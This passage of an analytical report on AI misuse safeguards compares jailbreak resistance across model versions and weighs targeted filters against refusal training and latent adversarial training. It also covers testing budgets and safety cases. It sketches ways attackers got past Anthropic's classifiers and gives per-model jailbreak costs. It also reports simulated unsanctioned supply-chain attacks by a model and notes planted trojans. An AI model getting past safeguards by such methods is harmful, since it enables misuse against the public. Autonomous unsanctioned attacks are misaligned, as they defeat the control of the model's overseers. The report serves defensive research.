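| Flagship | One sample | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Google, newest | −2.7 points (not significant) | −10.7 points |
| DeepSeek, middle | −1.1 points (not significant) | −11.4 points |
| Qwen, middle | +0.5 points (not significant) | +7.4 points |
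| Z.ai, middle | −1.4 points (not significant) | +4.2 points |
| Moonshot, middle | +0.5 points (not significant) | +3.6 points |

With one sample, none of these changes is clear. With 50 samples, Google and DeepSeek improve while the other three get worse, apparently because their middle models stopped producing any secure solution to some tasks. The single-sample result is more relevant to a programmer who accepts the model's first answer. The 50-sample result is more useful when someone can pick out the secure program, or for finding out whether the model can write one at all.

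The study made 28 such comparisons and used a 5% threshold for significance, so one or two could appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed. The results for some types of weakness also depend on only one or two tasks. Models within a family differed in size and specialisation, so the study can show that an upgrade changed security but usually not why.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how much effort its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

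The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That phrase suggests a steadier trend than two systems can establish. AISI doesn't say that the two are successive models from one company, so some of the difference may be between developers rather than over time.

Not all weak points became harder to exploit. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few categories. A single average for that model would depend mostly on how many biological requests the test included.

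AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It thinks the effort and resources a developer puts into safeguards matter most. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a neglected weakness to disappear just because its next model is more capable.

Results from different experts are also hard to compare. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports finding none for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI had reported, so the two groups may also have tested different safeguards.

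### What carries over to the next ranking

Success rates for each kind of harm and attack carry over poorly from one version to the next. Fable 5's two worst categories, child safety and ethical and social harm, produced 38% of the successful attacks on it. The same categories produced 25% of the successes on Fable 5.1, close to their 22% share of the requests, so a developer that used the old ranking to choose two categories for Fable 5.1 would have done little better than choosing requests at random. Fable 5.1's own two worst categories produced 41% of the successes from 26% of the requests.

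These percentages count every success equally, so they don't measure total harm. Child exploitation may deserve more effort than insults even if far fewer of its attacks succeed. The change of attacker could also have contributed to the shift, but unless developers know that it did, they have to measure the categories again.

Severity also needs to be reassessed, because a new model may be able to do more damage when its safeguards fail. AISI tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, with the models' safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. If a new version halved the success rate of cyber jailbreaks but made each success ten times as damaging, the expected loss per attempt would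 be five times as high, even though a jailbreak test would show an improvement.

The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still considered the results a significant step up in capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the centre advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, though one of its senior officials said only the urgency of its advice was new.

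A model's tendency to cause harm without an attacker can also change between versions. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through its software or suppliers. Retesting only jailbreaks would miss a change like this.

Some weaknesses persist from one version to the next. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that almost every model handled log injection and HTTP response splitting badly at every stage. Log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, and response splitting lets an attacker alter a web server's reply. A separate study they cite, by Cannavale and colleagues (2026), found both weaknesses on the same set of tasks in successive GPT, Claude and Llama models. GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working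 programs, but OpenAI's newest flagship lost part of that gain. A developer can reasonably keep treating both weaknesses as priorities for the next model unless new tests show they are gone.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. It is therefore safer to assume that the next model will have one too, though the requests and methods that work may change. That assumption can justify monitoring or limits on access before anyone has found the new weak point, but developers can't use it to tell which category of harm needs a better filter.

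Fixes outside the model may last longer than fixes within it. In the code study, 73% of working Go programs that verified digital signatures did so insecurely, compared with 4% in Python. Python's library requires the programmer to specify the verification method, so almost all the Python programs used a safe one. A developer that requires the safe option in its own software can keep that protection when it changes models, as long as the new model still uses the software.

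A defense that worked in one model version still needs testing in the next, even if strong results might make the test seem unnecessary. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each resisted almost all of about 47,000 attempts that used fixed ways of disguising a request, with attack success rates of 0.17% and 0.04%. Franco didn't run this test on Fable 5.1, so the study doesn't show whether the protection survived the update.

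Repeating old tests makes versions comparable, but a developer that uses only old tests may overestimate its progress. The coding tasks are older than most of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, so some models may have been trained on them. Developers may also train specifically against known attacks. If a developer replaces all the old tests, it can measure progress only by running the new ones on the old model too, which isn't possible if that model is no longer available. Google had already withdrawn the two Gemini 1.5 models, so Santos de Moura and colleagues had to reuse earlier results for them.

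## Do targeted or general safeguards perform better?

General safeguards are attractive when weak points keep moving, because the developer doesn't need to know where the next one will be. A targeted safeguard may still be the better choice if it works far better on its target, but how long that advantage lasts depends on the target. A safeguard against one kind of attack is easier to get around than a safeguard against one kind of harm. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon can easily reword a request, but probably won't settle for help with a phishing email instead.

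### Filters for weapons information

The best-documented safeguard against one kind of harm is a pair of filters from Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. A prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an improved version covered only chemical weapons.

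The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow school chemistry. A model trained only to be helpful writes examples of both blocked and allowed requests and answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples, disguises some as jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. It then fine-tunes language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The training data include many kinds of attack, even though the filters target one kind of harm.

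Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten weapons questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had found one that answered all ten in at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for public use. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a mistake in its own setup that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter raised a flag, so a better filter would not have fixed the problem.

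The improved filters were much less strict. On attacks using techniques absent from their training data, they cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

These tests also show how much the model's general refusal training achieved. Sharma and colleagues had kept only the prompts that worked on a model without that training, so an 86% success rate means the training stopped 14% of them. In another test, they sampled prompts from the people who had attacked the prototype. About 16% of these attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, and 0.5% with both filters added. In both tests, refusal training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked,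 and the filters stopped nearly all the rest.

That comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage to the filters. Collections of jailbreaks contain many methods that people developed to beat refusal training, and the model dates from 2024. Refusal training also covers bomb-making, fraud and many other harms, none of which these tests counted.

### A cheaper set of filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* later reported two kinds of attack that could get past the filters. One scatters a harmful request among innocent material, and the other disguises the answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It then reduced the compute required by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final system, the lightweight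 classifier is a probe, which reads the model's internal activations.

In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute figures are relative to the earlier filters.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Compute |
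|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the earlier filters increased compute by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would increase it by less than 1%, though the two papers used different versions of the filters.

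The gain in protection is much less certain. If discoveries occur at random, one discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is higher than the rate measured for the earlier filters. Anthropic also changed the protected model between some tests, and the questions and rewards at least once. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

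The like-for-like reduction in the refusal rate is about a third, from the 0.073% the paper measured for the earlier filters to 0.05% for the final system. The paper compares the final rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. Two of the intermediate systems refused fewer ordinary requests than the final one.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If ten of those million requests came from people trying to make weapons, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. Scientists probably receive a disproportionate share of these mistaken refusals, since the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

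Covering more kinds of harm can also lead to more wrongful refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a longer list of forbidden topics will border on more legitimate questions. Later engineering lowered the rate for the broader set. Still, twenty separate filters that each refused a different 0.05% of requests would together refuse 1% of them.

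### Does protection spill over to other harms?

Anthropic designed its chemical-weapons filters to protect only against chemical weapons. The list of content they should let through includes requests about hacking hospitals, ransomware and building bombs, which other safeguards have to handle. Anthropic would count blocking these requests as an error by the filters. Sharma and colleagues say that spelling out what the filters should allow is essential for limiting needless refusals.

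A model with strong protection in one domain can therefore be weak in others. Davies found this in one unnamed model, which held out far longer against jailbreaks for biological misuse than for other harms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison, for which FAR.AI tested the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an expert chose. They tried the attacks on harmful requests in five domains. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any domain. To save money, they first tested each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four.

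They also estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
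| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they estimate that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. That minimum is the same in every such case, so it doesn't indicate whether Claude's protection against biological misuse is stronger than Grok's.

The two weaker models fit the pattern that Davies described, with much better protection for biology than for the other domains. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 fits it too. The expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues don't know what the company changed.

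The biology result is less certain because the automated judge missed 33% of the successful biology attacks that human reviewers identified, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of successes at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be that evenly spread, because the same judge confirmed ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But it may have missed other jailbreaks, which would make biology look safer than it is.

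Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in all five domains, so strong protection doesn't have to be narrow. All five are severe misuse risks, though, and companies have focused most of their safeguard work on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The leaderboard doesn't cover less urgent harms. Franco's tests included them, and Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models against misinformation attacks. The leaderboard also evaluates each company's whole system, so its results can't separate the effect of filters from that of general training.

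Another limit is that Timm and colleagues tested every model only with attacks they had fixed in advance. They left out methods that adjust to a model's replies, which they say can work especially well against the strongest safeguards. They also scored the models only on harmful requests, so a model could do well by refusing too much.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report found no universal biological jailbreak for that model, and it gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The post also gives $24 for cyber, while the table above gives $206, apparently because the post uses a simpler measure of average cost.

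Some of the leaderboard's results favour general safeguards. The expert found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 from twice as many random attacks, and the expert's jailbreaks were more likely to work in three or more domains. A company using separate filters would need one for every domain to stop such a jailbreak, while better general training might stop it everywhere.

Attackers can also move to another company's model. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" until they find one that helps. A company with strong biology safeguards may push some attackers towards competitors, so harm to society would fall by less than the company would estimate from its own figures. Those attackers would still have to find a competitor with weak biology safeguards, and neither of the two weaker models offered an easy route in that domain.

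### Training against attacks that nobody has found

A developer can instead aim a safeguard at a particular kind of attack, as ordinary adversarial training does. The model may then learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found that the defences of the time gave image classifiers little protection against kinds of distortion they had not been trained on.

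Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need for examples by making adversarial changes inside the model instead of in the input. The technique dates from 2018. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) studied it as a defence against failures that developers haven't anticipated.

Suppose the first layers of a model turn an input x into internal activations g(x), and the remaining layers, h, turn those into an output. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the small change δ to the input that makes the error L as large as possible:

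max L(h(g(x + δ)), y), with the size of δ at most ε

Here y is the correct response, and ε limits how large the change can be. Latent adversarial training moves the change to the activations:

max L(h(g(x) + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

In each round, the developer runs an input through the first layers, searches for the most damaging change to the activations, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct response despite the change. The developer doesn't need to know what text would cause such a change, or whether any text could.

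A hypothetical example shows how a general safeguard might stop more attacks than a targeted one. Suppose a model represents how dangerous a request seems as a single number and refuses anything above 1. A plainly worded harmful request scores 1.5, but the same request in cipher scores 0.9, so the model answers it. Training on ciphers would stop only that attack. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse the original request even when its score drops by up to 0.8, the model has to refuse anything above about 0.7. It then resists the cipher and any other disguise that lowers the score by less than 0.8, including those nobody has thought of. However, a disguise that lowers the score to 0.4 still works, and the model now refuses a harmless chemistry question that scores 0.8.

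Real models use thousands of numbers, and an attack may change them in a direction that training didn't cover. The developer must also choose ε, which sets a trade-off between resistance and ordinary performance. If ε is too small, the training covers little more than the original inputs, but if it is too large, the model has to give the same response to activations that represent quite different requests.

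The original form of latent adversarial training searches for the change that makes the model's error largest. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version from 2024, which searches for changes that cause chosen harmful behaviours. It doesn't require examples of the attacks that might produce those behaviours. Anthropic's filters serve a similar purpose but are trained on a wide variety of attacks.

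Casper and colleagues report that latent adversarial training improved robustness to new kinds of attack in image classification, language understanding and text generation. It also helped against trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model to appear only after a trigger, and it needed no examples of the triggers. This would help a developer that suspects its training data contains planted documents but can't find them.

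They also found that some methods meant to make a model more robust weakened it against new failures. A developer that tests the model only against the attacks used in training would see an improvement and miss the damage.

### Do defences hold against new attacks?

More recent tests suggest that training on known attacks helps against new ones if the training is varied enough, but that persistent attackers can still find gaps. In early trials, Sharma and colleagues trained a model on attacks that had worked and found that the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. They give no figures, but this was one reason they turned to separate filters. Larger filters and more training data improved detection, and adding more ways of transforming the examples generally did too.

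A test can be too easy even when its attacks are new to the filter. The improved filters kept the success rate below 5% on techniques absent from their training data, but nobody had adapted most of those attacks to the filters. When people spent longer attacking a later version, they found 13 serious jailbreaks. Four of these got the model to answer every question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and took an average of 27 hours of work by the finders' own estimates.

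*Constitutional Classifiers++* includes another test with the same limitation. Its probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never appeared in the training data. They had aimed those attacks at other systems, so the result measures how well the probe handles unfamiliar attackers, but not how well it would handle attackers who had studied it.

A successful attack may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two attacks on the earlier filters reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A filter that forces attackers to use clumsy methods therefore gives some protection even when it fails. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on this protection.

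General training against jailbreaks also appears to be improving. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that new training techniques made the model significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for the same release, so an outsider comparing the two models would have trouble telling how much each change contributed to any improvement.

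Reporting results separately for each kind of attack can expose uneven protection. Cisco, which tested 15 models, recommends that developers publish success rates for each family of attack with every release. It also suggests a manual review when a model's success rates under two testing regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. A single average can hide such a gap, particularly if the developer has trained against the attacks that make up most of the test.

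### What each kind of safeguard buys

The table shows results for four approaches. The weapons filters and general refusal training were tested against the same chemical-weapons attacks, but the other figures come from different tests.

| Safeguard | Protection on its target | Protection elsewhere | Cost to ordinary users | Speed of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters | Cut attack success from 86% to under 5% | None intended for other harms | Latest version refuses 0.05% of requests | Edit the rules and retrain the filters |
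| General refusal training | Stopped 14% of the same attacks | Covers many kinds of harm | No comparable figure | Retrain the model |
| Training on known attacks | No comparable figure | Unreliable in Anthropic's early trials | No comparable figure | Collect examples and retrain the model |
| Latent adversarial training | Has no single attack as its target | Helped against some unseen attacks and trojans | No comparable figure | Retrain the model |

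For a severe harm that the developer can describe in advance, the evidence favours a targeted filter. It stops many more attacks than refusal training alone, and its cost is now low. It is also quicker to change than the model. Sharma and colleagues say they could adapt their filters to new weaknesses without collecting data by hand, though they don't say how long this took. Changing how pretraining data is filtered takes much longer.

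General safeguards have the advantage when the developer can't describe the harm, or when there are too many harms to build a filter for each. A weapons filter won't stop an agent from deleting a customer's files by mistake, but restricting the agent's access limits the damage. None of these studies compares filters with restrictions of that kind, so any claim that one is a better use of effort rests on judgement.

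The choice also depends on how much of the total risk the targeted safeguard addresses. Suppose a developer can add either refusal training that stops 14% of attacks in every domain or a filter that stops 95% in one domain. Ignoring wrongful refusals, the filter prevents more harm if its domain accounts for more than about 15% of the expected harm (0.14 divided by 0.95). The filter is therefore the better choice for a developer that attributes half of its expected harm to biological weapons, while the training is better for one that faces twenty equally serious kinds of harm. However, companies already do some refusal training, and the next round may stop fewer attacks than the last.

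None of these studies compared the two kinds of safeguard on equal budgets. Sharma and colleagues were unsure whether methods that change a model's internal workings, including latent adversarial training, could match their filters alone, but didn't test this. A company also pays for training once per model version, but pays for a filter for as long as the model runs. If latent adversarial training costs $2 million per version and a filter adds 1% to a $500 million annual bill for running the model, the filter costs $5 million a year. Training would then be cheaper for a company that releases two versions a year ($4 million) and more expensive for one that releases three ($6 million).

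## How should the split change as weaknesses are found?

A developer can shift its safety effort each time testers or attackers find a weakness. The single-period allocation model left this out, so it couldn't show how much effort to use at the start and how much to reserve for repairs.

### Protect first, or wait and repair?

Böhme and Moore (2010) study this choice with their iterated weakest-link model. A defender owns an asset that attackers can reach by several routes, each blocked by a separate defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows exactly. In each round, the defender decides which defences to have, and the attacker takes the cheapest open route if it is profitable. The defender then knows where the weakest link was and can block it in the next round.

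In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. Of the 25 routes, the cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. If the defender's estimates are exact, 11 defences are enough, because the next route would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the attack would bring in.

The table shows the best number of defences when the estimates are less reliable. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of the true attack costs around the estimates.

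| Uncertainty | Defences, if the defender can invest only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with one chance to invest buys an extra defence when it is slightly unsure, but none when it is very unsure, because too much of the money would go to the wrong places. A defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and uses the attacks to decide where to add more. At an uncertainty of $1,000, this raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%, even though more attacks succeed. The return is the losses avoided minus the spending, as a percentage of the spending.

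Böhme and Moore illustrate the pattern with British bank cards. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card much faster than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers devices that check the PIN for online purchases too.

Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, list the conditions under which it can be rational to underinvest in defences at first. The defender must be able to add defences later and be unsure which attacks are easiest. Successful attacks must not be catastrophic, and changing the defences must cost fairly little.

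How well the last condition holds depends on the stage of the AI pipeline. A developer can retrain an output filter without touching the model, but changing the pretraining data means pretraining again. Böhme and Moore find that when changes have large fixed costs, a moderately uncertain defender should protect more at the start. This gives developers a reason to settle the data filter before training and leave more of the deployment budget uncommitted.

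### Harms that a repair can't undo

At the highest uncertainty in the table, the defender's best plan is to accept an attack in about a third of the rounds, or roughly eight of 25. The defender can tolerate this because each attack takes only 2.5% of the asset.

A simpler calculation shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose there are n possible weak points, m of them are really weak, and protecting any one costs c. If the developer waits, attackers exploit each real weakness k times before the repair is ready, and each breach costs L. Protecting everything first costs n·c, while waiting costs m·(k·L + c). Waiting is cheaper if

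k·L < c·(n/m − 1)

If only one of ten possible weak points is actually weak and protecting each costs $1 million, waiting to find and repair the weakness is cheaper than protecting all ten as long as the breaches before the repair cost less than $9 million in total. If two of the ten are weak, the limit falls to $4 million for each. The harm from a chatbot that sometimes gives rude answers is probably well below either figure. If a breach could cause $10 billion of harm, protecting all ten is cheaper even if there is only a 1% chance that a weakness exists, because waiting would have an expected cost of about $100 million, compared with $10 million for protection.

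Fixing a weakness also can't undo some of the harms it allowed. If a thief has copied the model's weights, the developer can close the security hole but can't get the copy back. Similarly, fixing the model doesn't remove a weapon that someone has already made with its help.

Two other assumptions make waiting look better than it would be for an AI company. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, though they acknowledge that insecurity can also harm the public. Most of the harm from misuse of an AI model would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counted only its own losses would wait too often. Böhme and Moore also assume that the defender sees every attack and understands what it reveals. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff had an alert and let the test continue, so the company took on the downside of waiting without getting the benefit.

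### Paying to find weak points before release

A developer can pay its own people to look for weak points instead of waiting for attackers to find them. Heitzenrater and colleagues add design reviews and software tests to the iterated model. Both make the remaining attacks more expensive and give the defender a more accurate ranking of the attack routes. Each extra review or test helps less than the one before.

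They use almost the same example as Böhme and Moore, but start with an uncertainty of $16,000:

| Work before release | Return on security spending | Best number of defences at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 0 |
| 1 review, 1 test | 34.5% | 5 |
| 5 reviews, 1 test | 40.6% | 4 |
| 1 review, 5 tests | 39.4% | 4 |
| 8 reviews, 24 tests | 44.6% | 3 |
| 25 reviews, 25 tests | 42.6% | 3 |

One review and one test raise the return by 9.4 percentage points. Increasing these to eight reviews and 24 tests adds another 10.1 points, but the reviews and tests themselves cost 12 times as much. With 25 of each, the developer spends too much on looking for weaknesses.

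These percentages come from assumed costs and success rates, and the model assumes that engineers correctly fix every weakness they find. It also assumes that a repair costs about ten times as much in each later phase, as studies of conventional software suggest. AI development only partly fits that pattern, since repeating safety fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to repeat pretraining. The result therefore supports looking for weaknesses early more strongly than it supports making every repair early.

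### How much a clean test shows

Testing has its own version of the choice between concentrating and spreading. Suppose a model fails a certain kind of test with probability p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

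If a developer runs 300 tests on one of ten categories of harm and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below about 1%, but it has learned nothing about the other nine. If it instead runs 30 tests on each category and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident for each one that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The broad plan is better than those ten separate bounds suggest. With no failures in 300 evenly divided tests, the developer can also be 95% confident that the average failure rate over the ten categories is below about 1%. But one category could fail 10% of the time if the other nine never failed. The 1% average is the relevant figure if accidents hit all ten categories equally often, but a strategic attacker would look for the category that fails 10% of the time.

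The developer can also divide the tests by severity. Suppose failures in one category do ten times as much damage as failures in any of the other nine. To make the largest possible expected loss the same in every category, the developer should give the severe category ten times as many tests as each of the others. That means about 158 of the 300 tests for the severe category and about 16 for each of the others. If the tests found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.9% in the severe category and 19% in each of the others.

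The bounds hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use and real attacks. Testing 300 rewordings of one request provides much less information than testing 300 different requests. For severe harms, the bound may need to be well below 1%, because attackers can keep trying.

### Tests that follow the failures

An adaptive scheme starts with a few tests in every category, then shifts the remaining tests towards the categories where failures appear. This usually finds more failures than an even split. Statisticians call this kind of task a bandit problem, after a gambler deciding how long to try each slot machine before settling on one.

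A scheme that counts failures may neglect rare ones, however severe. Suppose a developer has 300 tests for ten categories. The model fails 20% of the tests for insults and 1% of the tests for help with a dangerous weapon, and it never fails in the other eight categories. A weapons failure does 100 times as much damage as an insult, so the expected harm per attempt is five times as high for weapons.

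The developer runs ten tests in each category and gives the other 200 to the categories with failures. The first ten tests have an 89% chance of revealing a problem with insults, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one with weapons, so the weapons category usually gets no more tests. Its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper bound after ten clean tests, and the developer might mistake the lack of failures for safety.

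The developer could instead run each test in the category where the upper bound on the failure rate, multiplied by the severity, is highest. After ten clean tests, weapons score 26 (0.26 × 100). If two of the ten insult tests failed, the upper bound for insults is about 51%, so they score only 0.51. Under this rule, all 200 remaining tests go to weapons, and the developer learns little more about anything else. Setting a minimum for every category, then taking severity into account when dividing the rest, avoids both extremes.

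Finding a failure is also a separate task from measuring its rate. Two failures in ten tests are enough reason for the developer to address insults. It would learn more by repairing the problem and testing the repair than by running another 200 tests on the faulty version.

Adaptive testing also distorts the overall failure rate. In the example above, if all 200 extra tests go to insults, the model will fail about 14% of the 300 tests, compared with about 2% under an even split. To compare two versions of the model, the developer should use the failure rates in each category, or keep a fixed set of tests that it never reassigns.

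### From red-team hours to a decision

A developer also needs to know when a new weakness is serious enough to act on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company could turn red-teaming results into a risk estimate and keep updating it after release. The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

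Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the company plots the number of answers each tester obtains against the time spent evading the safeguards. When the company would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester instead of banning them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which it estimates in a separate test.

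The next step is to work out how this extra time changes the chance of harm. If the attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) more days, then

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Safeguards delay attackers, and some give up before they succeed. The company estimates how many people try each year, how long each is willing to keep trying, and how much damage a success would do. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant.

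Here is an example with invented figures. Twenty people a year make an attempt. Half give up after 60 days and half after 120. Each needs answers to 100 requests, makes two a day, and has a 1% chance of success once all 100 are answered. Nobody can succeed without the assistant. If the assistant had no safeguards, all 20 people would finish in 50 days, and the expected number of successes would be 0.2 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, only the ten who persist for 120 days finish, and the expected number falls to 0.1.

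Suppose a red-teamer finds a jailbreak that cuts the extra time from 30 days to five. All 20 people can then finish in 55 days, so the estimate returns to 0.2. If the company's limit is 0.15, it has to act, even though nobody has yet used the jailbreak to cause harm.

Clymer and colleagues give the company three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps red-teaming after release, and lets the testers use jailbreaks from social media or black markets, as real attackers could. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant, and it should do so before the risk reaches the limit.

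Whether a month is short enough depends on how quickly an attacker could cause harm. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit. The general condition is

time to notice + time to repair or restrict < time until the risk exceeds the limit

If noticing the jailbreak took three weeks and the response took a month, the company in that simulation would still have several weeks to spare. If someone could cause the harm within four days of finding a jailbreak, the same company would respond far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. A developer that faces one has to rely on protections already in place or withhold that capability from the public.

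No company had tested this safety case in a real deployment when it was written. It describes its risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its one-month figure is arbitrary. The estimates of attackers' patience and number of attempts come from expert judgement, which the earlier risk models showed can vary enormously. The testing procedure is more solid than the final risk figure. It requires testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, are paid for finding weaknesses and own no shares in the company. The company must also decide in advance what result would make it act, which is useful even if the exact limit is debatable.

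### How fast can a repair work?

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company uses newly discovered jailbreaks to update its model and filters every 24 hours. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had already tested in *Rapid Response* whether such repairs could work from very few examples.

They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each protected by a filter that checked the user's request. For each kind, the defender saw as few as one successful example. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks, and the defender retrained the filter on them along with harmless requests. Retraining cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack, and by more than 15 for altered versions that the defender hadn't seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

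When the defender retrained the filter on only the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. Adding the artificial examples lowered this to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also tried blocking text that matched patterns written by a language model. This worked well against repeats of the same attacks but much less well against altered versions. A developer that tested a repair only on the attack that prompted it could therefore mistake a narrow fix for a broad one.

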